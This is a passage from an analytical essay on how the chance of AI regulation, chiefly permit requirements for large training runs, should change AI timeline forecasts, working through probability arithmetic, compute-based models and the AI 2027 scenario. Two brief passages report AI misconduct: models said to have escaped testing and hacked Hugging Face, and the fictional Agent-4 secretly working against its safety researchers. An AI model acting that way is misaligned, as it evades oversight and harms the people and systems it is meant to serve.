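Most current proposals stop short of requiring approval, so the probability for the third step is low. For example, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recommends a procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause a model's deployment in the most serious cases, which is a stop order. The Metaculus forecasts of 10 percent for a veto and 35 percent for safety checks imply a somewhat higher figure, a little over a quarter. But a "formal veto" could also be a stop order, so 25 percent is a reasonable upper value.

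The last step is unlikely because approval systems usually start with release, and the leading bill gives officials little they could use before training. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act weighs catastrophic risk against the expected benefits of a model "made available or used" in commerce. That standard would be hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet. The high value of 30 percent allows for growing worry about theft and self-improving AI.

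Multiplying four low values or four high ones exaggerates the range, because the four judgments are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The middle column has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out an event that would raise all four probabilities at once, such as a severe accident with a model still in development.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of such an accident before 2030, and that it would raise the probabilities of the four steps to 90, 90, 50 and 40 percent. The chance of a permit requirement after the accident would be about 16 percent. Weighting that by 10 percent and the middle column's estimate by 90 percent gives a total of 2.6 percent, more than half of which comes from the accident scenario. If an accident only tripled the chance of a permit requirement, as in the 2023 workshop's forecast for limits on training compute, the total would be 1.3 percent.

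About 2 percent is therefore a reasonable estimate for the United States. This corresponds to a constant yearly chance of about 0.7 percent or, more realistically, 0.5 percent in each of 2027 and 2028 and 1 percent in 2029. Adding the earlier estimates of 1 percent for the European Union and 3 percent for the United Kingdom gives at most a 6 percent chance that any of the three enacts a permit requirement for training runs before 2030. The true total would be somewhat lower because an accident serious enough to persuade one government might well persuade another.

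## How a chance of regulation changes a forecast date

A 2 percent chance that the US will require permits for large training runs is too small to change most timeline forecasts much. But forecasters disagree about that chance, and other kinds of slowdown are more likely. The Swift Centre's panel, for example, gave a 19 percent chance that deliberate slowing would delay very capable AI by at least a year. The same arithmetic applies to other estimates of the chance of permits and to other kinds of slowdown.

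### The formula and an example

The calculation needs three quantities:

- T0 is the date AI would reach some level of capability with no permit requirement.
- P is the date a permit requirement takes effect, which may be a year or more after enactment.
- D is the delay the requirement adds.

If T0 comes before P, the requirement is too late to matter and AI arrives at T0. Otherwise AI arrives at T0 + D.

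A forecast of T0 is a conditional forecast. The AI Futures Project, a group that regularly updates its timeline forecasts, publishes this kind, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) states that its dates assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible." To turn such a forecast into an all-things-considered one, a forecaster works out the chance of arrival by a given date with a permit requirement and without one, then averages the two, weighting each by its probability. Let F(t) be the chance that T0 comes by date t, and q the chance of a permit requirement. For any date t after P:

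Chance of arrival by t = (1 − q) × F(t) + q × (the larger of F(P) and F(t − D))

The last term includes F(P) because AI that arrives before the requirement takes effect arrives on time either way.

Suppose a forecaster who assumes no permit requirement gives AI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 15 percent in 2029 and 12 percent in 2030. The total chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is 52 percent. If a permit requirement takes effect at the start of 2029 and delays any later arrival by one year, the chances for 2027 and 2028 stay the same, but the 15 percent from 2029 moves to 2030, and the 12 percent from 2030 moves to 2031. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls to 40 percent.

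If the permit requirement has only a 20 percent chance, the combined figure is 0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 40, or 49.6 percent. A three-year delay would push the 2029 arrivals past 2030 as well, leaving 25 percent. With a 50 percent chance of that longer delay, the combined figure is 38.5 percent.

| Arrival by the end of | No permit | Certain permit, 1-year delay | Certain permit, 3-year delay | 20% chance of 1-year delay | 50% chance of 3-year delay |
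|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2029 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 37% | 32.5% |
| 2030 | 52% | 40% | 25% | 49.6% | 38.5% |

A forecaster considering several versions of the law can use the same calculation with more terms. With an 80 percent chance of no permit requirement, a 15 percent chance of a one-year delay and a 5 percent chance of a three-year delay, the probability by the end of 2030 falls from 52 percent to about 48.9 percent. If the chance of a permit requirement is only 2 percent, the probability is 51.8 percent with a one-year delay and 51.5 percent with a three-year delay. Nobody can estimate the original 52 percent precisely enough for differences this small to matter.

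### Why a likely law can matter less than an unlikely one

A permit requirement that was certain to take effect at the start of 2031 would not change the 52 percent, and neither would any other law that took effect after the date in question, however strict.

A law can also be likely to pass early but cause little delay. If the 12 percent for 2030 is spread evenly over the year, each month of delay takes one point off the total. A permit requirement with a 90 percent chance and a two-month review would therefore lower the forecast by 1.8 points, to 50.2 percent. That is less than the effect of the 20 percent chance of a one-year delay.

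Local restrictions on data centers can be numerous and still cause little delay. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports an October count by SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chips and data centers. About 21 gigawatts of planned capacity was in areas with moratoriums, but the firm expected delays to only about 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects. Most of the bans didn't cover the project's site or the kind of permit it needed, or ended too soon to delay it.

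Statewide freezes, too, can fail to stop all permitting. Two advocacy groups found 35 permitting actions by Texas regulators in the weeks after Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on data center permits (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*).

Fortune (2026) reported in June that the research firm Data Center Watch had found at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that were delayed or cancelled in the first three months of the year. The count is less reassuring for the industry, but it doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis, because it covers local opposition in general, including protests that never led to a law. It suggests that a forecaster who looks only at laws will miss part of the slowdown.

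An unlikely law affects the later years of a forecast most. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a permanent ban starting in 2029. That lowers the probability of arrival by the end of 2030 by 2.7 percentage points, and it can't lower the probability for any date by more than 10 points. The median, the date by which arrival is 50 percent likely, moves by about three months, from the end of October 2030 to late January 2031, if the probability keeps rising by one point a month.

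The date by which arrival is 90 percent likely can move much further. A forecast that includes the possible ban reaches 90 percent only when the forecast without it reaches about 97 percent. If the forecast without the ban reaches 90 percent in 2040 and 97 percent in 2055, a 10 percent chance of a ban moves the date by 15 years. Few forecasters put much probability on any single year that far out, so it takes many years to add a few percentage points.

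Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* applies similar reasoning to the gap between the arrival of AGI and its wide use. It attributes almost all of its probability that the gap exceeds 10 years to regulation, even though it puts the regulatory delay to Waymo's self-driving cars at only about five years.

The average delay does not show this difference. In the example, 75 percent of the probability falls after the start of 2029. A 20 percent chance of a one-year delay therefore adds 0.15 years, about eight weeks, to the average arrival date, assuming AI arrives eventually. A 2 percent chance of a ten-year delay adds the same amount. But the first lowers the 2030 figure by 2.4 percentage points, and the second by about half a point.

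### What makes the delay longer or shorter

D is the total delay that permit reviews add across all the training runs still needed. If very capable AI is three runs away and each needs a four-month review, D could be a year. It would be much shorter if developers could apply for the next run's permit while the current run was still going.

A permit office could also approve every run but limit how fast runs grow. The delay would then be longer for more distant milestones. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) explain why in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by how long a software task takes people when AI agents can complete it with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while the compute used for research and training also grew exponentially. In their model, compute improves AI both by training larger models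 and by allowing experiments that lead to better methods. If compute grows half as fast, so does the task length.

If a permit regime halved the speed of AI progress from the start of 2029, the time remaining would double, so AI that was one year away would take two years, and AI that was four years away would take eight. In the worked example, the chance of arrival would reach 40 percent at the end of 2030, the same as with a fixed one-year delay. It would reach 52 percent at the end of 2032, two years later than without the regime.

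Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, the model predicts that AI able to do month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that AI able to do them 80 percent of the time will arrive seven years later than it otherwise would. The pattern is more useful here than the exact years, because the forecasts date from November 2025 and the slowdown comes from budgets rather than regulation. The model also assumes that compute, rather than researchers' labor, limits the development of new methods. If AI systems can speed up research without more compute, a limit on training runs would cause less delay than the model predicts.

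A pause can cause a delay shorter than the pause itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the path from an "Automated Coder," roughly an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers, to TED-AI, the expert-level AI in the Swift Centre's forecast. In this model, compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so growth in compute doubles that speed once a year. Better models also make research more productive, until the same compute yields progress ten times as fast. As a result, the first half of the path takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

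Suppose a government stopped all research at the halfway point for a year, while companies kept installing chips. When research resumed, companies would have twice as much capacity, so the second half would take about a month and a half instead of three. The one-year pause would therefore delay TED-AI by only about ten and a half months. A law that also discouraged companies from buying chips would prevent this speedup.

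### When the speed of AI affects the chance of a law

The averages so far use the same 20 or 50 percent chance of a permit requirement whether AI is progressing quickly or slowly, which is unlikely to be right.

Fast progress can lead to regulation by causing alarm. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, California's disclosure law, but asked the state to strengthen it after the company's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A disclosure law is far weaker than a permit requirement, but less capable models wouldn't have caused the incident that prompted OpenAI's request.

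Progress can also be too fast for lawmakers to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a legislature that became alarmed at the halfway point would have three months before TED-AI. Congress took about that long to pass the 1962 drug law after the thalidomide story broke, even though it already had a bill. Progress follows a similar path in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), slow at first and fast at the end. Both papers assume this acceleration rather than measure it, so the three-month figure is an illustration rather than a forecast.

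In the worked example, a one-year delay lowers the figure for the end of 2030 only through the scenarios in which AI would otherwise arrive during 2030, which have a 12 percent chance. The original calculation assumes a 20 percent chance of a permit requirement in those scenarios, which lowers the figure from 52 to 49.6 percent. If alarm at fast progress raises that chance to 40 percent, the figure is 52 − 0.4 × 12, or 47.2 percent. If progress is too fast for lawmakers to respond and the chance is only 5 percent, the figure is 51.4 percent. The overall chance of a permit requirement could be 20 percent in all three cases if the chance in the other scenarios differed slightly.

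Both effects could occur at once. If very capable AI arrived in 2027, governments would have no time to pass a permit law, and if it were still far off in 2040, there might be little demand for one. Governments might be most likely to require permits in time if it arrived somewhere between these two cases.

Forecasts that assume a permit requirement are also easy to misread if governments are more likely to impose one when AI is close. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2040 without any delay. Governments have a 40 percent chance of requiring a permit if AI is on track for 2030 and a 10 percent chance if it is on track for 2040, and the requirement always adds a year. AI was on track for 2030 in 80 percent of the cases with a permit requirement, so the average arrival date in those cases is 2033. The average without a requirement is 2036. Someone comparing the two averages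 might conclude that requiring permits brings AI forward by three years, although it always delays AI by one year.

Conditional prediction markets have the same problem. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* explains that they estimate what happens in worlds where the condition holds, which can differ from what would happen if someone made it hold. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* makes the same objection to using such markets to choose policies. A forecaster can avoid the mistake by estimating the chance of a permit requirement separately for fast and slow progress, then estimating the delay in each case.

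### Investment lost before a law takes effect

Companies and investors may react as soon as a permit requirement seems likely, which can slow AI progress even if the law never passes. The formula omits this effect because it includes no changes before P. In the worked example, a delay of about two and a half months, whether or not the law passes, would lower the 2030 figure as much as the 20 percent chance of a one-year delay.

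The sell-off after the midterms was partly a reaction to the chance of regulation. *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (Nam, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq fell more than 5 percent, and *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a 4.4 percent fall in the S&P 500. Lower share prices can make it more expensive to raise money for chips, but they don't show that anyone cancelled an order.

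An earlier market move is more informative about spending. In September, amid calls for a slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3 percent while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that investors were separating companies that depend on AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. If the investors are right, some of the largest buyers of chips might welcome a reason to buy fewer, and the slowdown could be larger than the law required.

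The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives some evidence on when regulation affects investment, because it was enacted in April 2016 but did not take effect until May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* found that after the law took effect, investment in European technology ventures fell relative to investment in ventures elsewhere, with "considerably lesser effects" in the two years before. This suggests that anticipation matters less than the law itself. Anticipation could be a bigger part of the effect for AI, though, because a company planning a data center has to commit billions of dollars years ahead, while a venture investor can wait to see how a privacy law works in practice.

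### Rushing to beat the date

A developer who expects a permit requirement in January 2029 has a reason to start its next run in December 2028. This works only if the law exempts runs already in progress. Suppose it does, and the decisive run takes six months. Models due in the first half of 2029 would then avoid the delay. If a three-year delay were otherwise certain, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 would be 32.5 percent instead of 25. Developers who started their runs early would raise that chance further.

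There is no good evidence that companies have rushed a training run for this reason, but data centers show why they might. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) notes that most of the capacity in areas with local restrictions either had legal protection already or wouldn't need the affected approval until the pause had ended. About three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 largest state markets was already under construction. Most of the 62 gigawatts due nationally in 2028 was not, and close to 30 percent of that year's additions are in Texas, which has a permit freeze. Barkin and colleagues estimate that the freeze would last about eight months if it ran through the 2027 legislative session. Developers who got their approvals before September avoided that risk, and other developers have probably noticed.

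Rushing a training run is harder than rushing a permit application, because the leading companies already compete to train as quickly as they can and may have few spare chips for an early start. A run that began early with too little compute might also produce a weaker model, which wouldn't bring the arrival date forward.

### Moving abroad

A permit requirement in one country can't delay AI worldwide for longer than it takes a developer to move its runs, or a foreign competitor to catch up. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* puts the best Chinese models about four months behind on one index of capability, and adds that the index arguably understates the gap. If a foreign developer six months behind continued at full speed, a three-year American delay would delay the first arrival anywhere by only six months. With a 50 percent chance of a permit requirement, the chance of arrival by the end of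 2030 would then be 49 percent instead of 38.5 percent. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they mean the first such AI in the world or in the United States.

The six-month limit may be too short. Foreign developers have fewer advanced chips, and if they rely partly on following American work, they would slow down when the Americans did.

Evidence that AI companies would move because of regulation is mostly indirect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) used economic reasoning to predict that research would probably leave the EU if its rules covered AI research and development. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent relative to US deals, and the amount invested by 13 percent, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of research on almost 98,000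 deals. The gap narrowed over time, and European investors' deals in the EU didn't fall significantly.

A training run is harder to move abroad than money, because it needs a huge number of chips and a great deal of power in one place. According to the British AI minister, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's data center capacity, so an American developer would have trouble finding room in other countries, though a British developer wouldn't. Congress could also require American companies to get approval for runs abroad, in which case moving the computers wouldn't be enough to avoid the requirement.

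### Staying under the threshold

A developer might avoid needing a permit by keeping its training run below the compute threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) shows that some techniques can reduce the training compute that a threshold counts while preserving a model's abilities, and recommends that regulators adjust their counting rules. The paper does not show that companies have used these techniques to escape a law.

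If avoidance worked perfectly, D would be zero. But a developer would probably lose some time redesigning its model, or accept a weaker one, and would choose this only if it were less of a setback than waiting for approval. Avoidance becomes less attractive the further the threshold is below the size of the largest runs. A developer planning a run of 10^27 FLOP would find it far harder to get under the Sanders-Casar bill's threshold of 10^25 than under one just below 10^27.

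## Forecasting models based on computing power

To adjust a forecast for a possible permit requirement, a forecaster first needs the date when AI with a given ability would arrive without one. Many forecasters derive that date from computing power. They estimate how much compute it would take to train such an AI, project how much compute developers will have each year, and find the year when developers will have enough. A permit requirement would directly limit how much compute developers could use, but most of these models don't include one.

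The best-known early model is the biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy released in 2020 in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*. Open Philanthropy released Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff in 2023. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) studies how large training runs can get, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates AI's effect on the world economy. The table also includes the compute slowdown model by Whitfill and colleagues.

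| Model | What it estimates | How it treats regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | When a developer could afford to train transformative AI | Ignores it |
| Epoch AI's scaling study, 2024 | The largest training run possible by 2030 | Ignores it for training, counts it for power supply |
| Davidson's takeoff model, 2023 | Years from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do them all | Leaves it inside investment growth |
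| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | How long a software task AI can complete | Leaves it inside compute growth |
| *GATE*, 2025 | The share of work AI can do, and the resulting economic growth | Lets users cap large training runs |

### From compute to a date

Suppose training an AI with a given ability takes 100 times as much compute as today's largest run. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, it will reach that size in log(100) ÷ log(4.5) years, or about 3.1. If permits hold growth to 2.25-fold a year, it will take about 5.7 years, a delay of about 2.6 years.

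Both growth rates are plausible. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year. A company can make its training runs grow faster than the supply of chips by buying a larger share of them, but it can't do this indefinitely. A permit causes less delay when something else is already slowing compute growth. For example, if a chip shortage held growth to 2.5-fold a year, the 100-fold increase would take 5.0 years without permits, and a permit requirement that limited growth to 2.25-fold would add only about eight months.

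### Software progress under a permit

The example so far assumes that algorithms don't improve, but developers keep finding better ones, and a permit requirement wouldn't forbid that. Modelers therefore often measure progress in "effective compute," which the slides for Davidson's model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, define as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If algorithms become twice as good, a run of 10^27 FLOP counts as 2 × 10^27.

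Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3.5 each year. The next table applies that figure to the example. The example requires 100 times as much ordinary compute in the first row and 100 times as much effective compute in the other two.

| Software progress | Wait if compute grows 4.5-fold a year | Wait if it grows 2.25-fold a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
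| None | 3.1 years | 5.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 3.5-fold a year in both cases | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 7 months |
| 3.5-fold a year, slowing in proportion to compute | 1.7 years | 3.1 years | 17 months |

The second row is closer to the effect of a training permit, and the third to the effect of a ban on new data centers. Developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also take compute. A data center ban would eventually limit experiments as well as training, but a permit requirement for large training runs would not restrict most experiments, because they are usually too small to need a permit. In one variation of their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses only a tenth of a developer's research compute. A developer waiting for a permit could move that tenth to experiments, but this would increase its experimental compute by only about a ninth.

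The 3.5-fold estimate is very uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, so the delay in the second row could be anywhere from a year to seven weeks. The estimate also relies on only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

The second row may also understate the delay. *GATE* warns that a single measure of effective compute doesn't capture how the value of an algorithm can vary with the scale of training. If developers can test some improvements only in very large runs, a permit requirement would slow software progress too.

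Other estimates suggest that software makes up for only part of a compute slowdown. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts that limits on compute will slow progress "somewhat," though extra investment in algorithms will offset part of the loss. In the basic model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving compute growth slows the growth in task length by 50 percent. When they add human researchers and let OpenAI's staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year, the slowdown is still about 45 percent, because hiring researchers helps little if they lack the compute to test their ideas.

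AI systems that do research could make up for more of a shortfall in compute. The model by Whitfill and colleagues rules this out by treating compute as the bottleneck in research. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* defends a similar view, noting that the record scores at the time on two prominent tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, came from fairly simple techniques and an enormous amount of compute. That is reasonable evidence about how people did research in 2022, but weaker evidence about AI researchers that could choose their experiments more carefully.

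### Models that ignore regulation

Cotra's report estimates when someone could afford to train "transformative AI," which she pictured as able to do almost any job a person can do remotely, especially scientific research. It starts from estimates of how much computation a human brain performs and assumes that a transformative model would be of comparable size. It then uses scaling laws to estimate how much training data a model of that size needs, and calculates the training compute from the model's size and the amount of data.

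The result depends heavily on how long the model must work before it gets feedback. Training takes far less computing power if the model can learn from tasks that take a second than if each task takes hours. Cotra didn't know which was right, so she gave weight to several possibilities. According to a summary by Epoch AI, she reserved 10 percent of the weight for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

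These models use three trends to turn the compute requirement into a date: how fast better algorithms reduce the requirement, how much compute a dollar buys, and how much a developer will spend on one run. At Cotra's 2020 figure of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $1 billion. AI becomes affordable in the first year that a developer is willing to buy enough compute to meet the falling requirement.

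The most natural place to model a permit requirement is the spending trend, because a developer that can't get approval can't spend its money on a large run. But Cotra used simple trend lines for all three trends, and wrote in 2022 that she "didn't put very much thought into" them. According to another comment on the update, the 2020 report excludes outside events that could halt AI research. A government refusing permits would be such an event, so the report's dates assume that no government stops AI development.

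Cotra nevertheless wrote in the update that the model's results had been "roughly close to my all-things-considered probabilities." That makes sense if she thought governments were unlikely to cause much delay, but someone who expected more regulation than she did would have had to move the dates later.

By August 2022, Cotra had moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. One reason was that she now thought AI that could do most AI research would be enough to count as transformative, because it could quickly develop AI that did everything else. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly 10, how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. She assumed that this amount would double every two and a half years, so the correction was equivalent to about eight years of hardware progress.

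The report also underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. It assumed that their efficiency would double about every two and a half years, but the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues implies a doubling in less than seven months. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, credits the report with predicting the AI boom but finds that a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible. So far, the report's largest known errors have come from its technical inputs rather than its omission of regulation, though that could change if a government imposed a long delay.

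Epoch AI's 2024 study examines whether training compute can keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and finds that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by then. That would be 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. The study doesn't forecast when AI will reach any level of ability, but someone who thinks a certain ability needs a run of that size can take 2030 as the earliest likely date for it.

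The study works out how large a run each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electric power, with data centers in several regions | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The lowest limit determines how large a training run can be, and Epoch AI expects that limit to be power. A permit rule would add a fifth limit, which would affect the size of runs only if it were lower than the other four. That would be the case if officials approved nothing above 10^28 FLOP, but if they approved everything up to 10^31 FLOP, power or chips would probably stop developers first.

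The study does consider regulation of electricity. Transmission lines typically take about 10 years to complete and often face political opposition, and new power plants have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Epoch AI therefore assumes that data centers will get no more power than utilities and independent analysts forecast. It adds that the political obstacles may weaken if the government wants to support AI. So the result includes some delay from power plant permits, but none from permits for training runs.

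Epoch AI goes no further because its analysis covers what developers could do if nobody stopped them and they had the money. A run of that size would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI leaves open whether companies or governments will pay for it.

A later study, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, considers regulation that applies after a model is finished. It forecasts that AI is unlikely to lead to newly approved drugs by 2030, because drugs that will pass clinical trials by then are already in development. Drug approval rules and others like them delay the benefits of AI without delaying AI itself, so including them in a timeline forecast does not account for the effect of training permits.

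### Regulation inside a guess about growth

Davidson's model extends Cotra's by letting better AI speed up its own development, instead of assuming steady trends. AI that can do more tasks earns more money, which attracts more investment and pays for larger training runs. It can also help design better chips and algorithms.

The model estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks than AI that could do 20 percent of them, measured by their economic value in 2020. It then calculates how quickly these feedback loops would close the gap. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives an estimate of about three years, with AI far beyond human ability less than a year later.

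A user who expects regulation can assume slower growth in investment. This only roughly approximates a permit requirement, because investment and training compute normally rise together, and a permit requirement would hold back training compute without holding back investment to match. A company refused a permit for a large run could still spend its money on chip design, experiments and running existing models. Two of the three feedback loops would continue, so lowering all investment would exaggerate the delay.

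If the three-year estimate is right, lawmakers might have little time to act. The EU's AI Act took a little over three years from the Commission's proposal to the Council's approval. If a government proposed a permit law only when AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and the law took as long to pass, AI would be able to do all of them by about the time it passed.

Whitfill and colleagues built their model to study the slower growth in OpenAI's own spending projections. They don't mention regulation, but the model accepts any path for compute, and users can enter their own on a website. Someone studying permits could enter a path that flattens in 2029 and see how long a software task AI could complete each year. The forecast would be the same whether permits, a chip shortage or a fall in investment caused the flattening.

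The model's main prediction is that, if algorithms stay the same, multiplying training compute by a given factor always multiplies the length of the tasks AI can do by some fixed factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama and Qwen families, each of which includes models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They estimate that 10 times as much compute makes the tasks about 2.8 times as long. The data fit this pattern well over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, but the gains seemed to shrink a little for the largest models.

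The estimated delay depends heavily on that small bend. With constant gains, the slowdown in OpenAI's projections delays AI that can do week-long tasks by two years. When Whitfill and colleagues let the gains shrink as the data suggest, the delay is seven years, because each step needs more compute than the one before and slower growth therefore lengthens the delay more. A permit requirement that slowed compute by the same amount could delay such AI by two years or seven, depending on whether the gains shrink, a pattern that is barely visible in the data.

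Epoch AI has also projected how many models will exceed particular compute thresholds up to 2030, which would give a permit office some idea of its workload. The projection depends on how much developers invest in the largest training run, how many models they release each year and how many of those use nearly as much compute as the largest. It includes a conservative and an aggressive scenario. Someone expecting permits could use the conservative one, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of a permit because it is based on past variation, current spending and possible bottlenecks.

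### Regulation as an explicit input

*GATE* comes closest to including a training permit. Its users can put "caps" on large training runs to imitate regulation of advanced AI, or they can tax chip purchases. They can then compare the results with an uncapped simulation.

The model has three linked parts. The first calculates how much effective compute comes from investment in chips and research. The second calculates what share of tasks AI can do with that compute. This share starts to rise once training reaches a certain amount of effective compute, then grows by the same number of percentage points with every tenfold increase until AI can do every task. The third calculates the economic growth that results from this automation, which pays for more investment.

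Suppose, for illustration, that getting from that starting point to full automation takes a millionfold increase, or six tenfold steps. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software 3.5-fold, each step takes about 10 months and all six take about five years. If a government then froze the size of the largest run, each step would take about 22 months through software progress alone, and all six would take about 11 years, roughly twice as long.

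This result depends on whether the cap limits actual operations or effective compute. A law would count actual operations, as the thresholds in the AI Act and the California law do, so better algorithms would let a developer train a stronger model under the same cap. A cap on effective compute would work like a law under which officials lowered the threshold every year to match improvements in software. The Sanders-Casar bill would give the secretary of its new department the power to do this, but most other proposals wouldn't.

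A cap is also an imperfect model of a permit requirement. A permit office might approve most applications after a few months, which would be better modeled as a delay before each large run. The single decision-maker in *GATE* is an imaginary planner who invests for the benefit of the whole world and can't move a training run to another country or race a competitor to start before the law takes effect. A cap in the model therefore works like a worldwide agreement that everyone obeys, so using one to simulate an American permit would tend to overstate the delay.

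According to its documentation, *GATE* leaves out competition between AI companies, partly to keep the calculations manageable. It also leaves out rules that would reserve some jobs, such as judge and lawyer, for people, though a later version may include them. Such rules would slow the spread of AI through the economy. In the model, they would also slow AI development, because lower economic growth would leave less money to invest in it.

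*Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2026 model discussed earlier, also includes government action as an explicit input, as a pause in research. Neither model includes the probability that a government will act, so a forecaster has to add that separately.

### The case for a baseline without policy

The main argument for leaving regulation out of a forecast is that policymakers need a baseline for judging new rules. A senator deciding whether to support a permit requirement wants to know when AI would arrive without one. If the forecast already included a 20 percent chance of permits, it would include part of the bill's effect, and that effect would look smaller than it is. Similarly, when the Congressional Budget Office projects the federal budget, it generally assumes that current laws will stay as they are, so that Congress can compare new bills with that projection.

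A baseline is also easier for readers to adjust. The Swift Centre's panelists disagreed so widely about whether the US government would slow AI that many of them would have rejected any single figure built into a model. A commenter on Cotra's announcement compares the biological anchors framework to a climate model and argues that forecasters should start with its forecast, then move the date earlier or later to account for whatever it leaves out.

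The objection is that many readers won't make the adjustment and will take the date for a prediction. Climate researchers had this problem with a high-emissions scenario called RCP8.5. Its designers placed it near the top of the range of futures without climate policy, but studies and news reports often called it "business as usual."

The comment on Cotra's update that quotes her exclusion of outside events also points out that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every conditional timeline would look bad in hindsight for omitting one of the biggest influences on the date. Compute-based models are especially vulnerable to this problem because they assume that AI requires enormous computing power, and chip factories cost billions of dollars and are easy for governments to find and control. The more these models are right that AI needs this much compute, the more a government could slow AI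 by restricting compute.

Someone who replied to that comment doubts that governments would act in time, because people tend to play down each advance in AI until it is too late. In 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models long before AI could do everything people can, which is evidence against the strongest version of this view. But the government acted on finished models, and it hasn't limited anyone's training compute.

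The comment about the 20-year delay also accepts that a conditional forecast isn't misleading if its author states the condition upfront. That standard is fair but hard to meet, because people often repeat a median date without the assumptions behind it. Forecasters could do better by publishing a second date that takes their own estimate of regulation into account.

A baseline that assumes no new policy still reflects existing policy, because the growth rates in these models come from years when the United States restricted chip exports to China and power plants waited for grid connections. The baseline also leaves out new policies that could speed AI up, such as approving power plants faster or paying for data centers. It therefore gives the date that follows if governments keep helping and hindering AI about as much as they did while the modelers were collecting their data, and the date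 could be earlier if governments help more.

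## Scenarios, trend models and expert surveys

Forecasters who don't start from computing power usually write detailed scenarios, extend a trend in what AI can do, or ask experts for dates. In some scenarios, governments slow AI. But numerical forecasts either assume that no government will do so or include that chance in a single date without estimating it separately.

### The two endings of AI 2027

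The best-known scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Vice President Vance read it, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research during 2027, while a Chinese rival stays about two months behind. By September, OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. The company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them.

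In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. The White House responds by expanding its existing contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of several government officials and the company's leaders. The committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in the "race" ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the "slowdown" ending. After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models while it builds a safer replacement.

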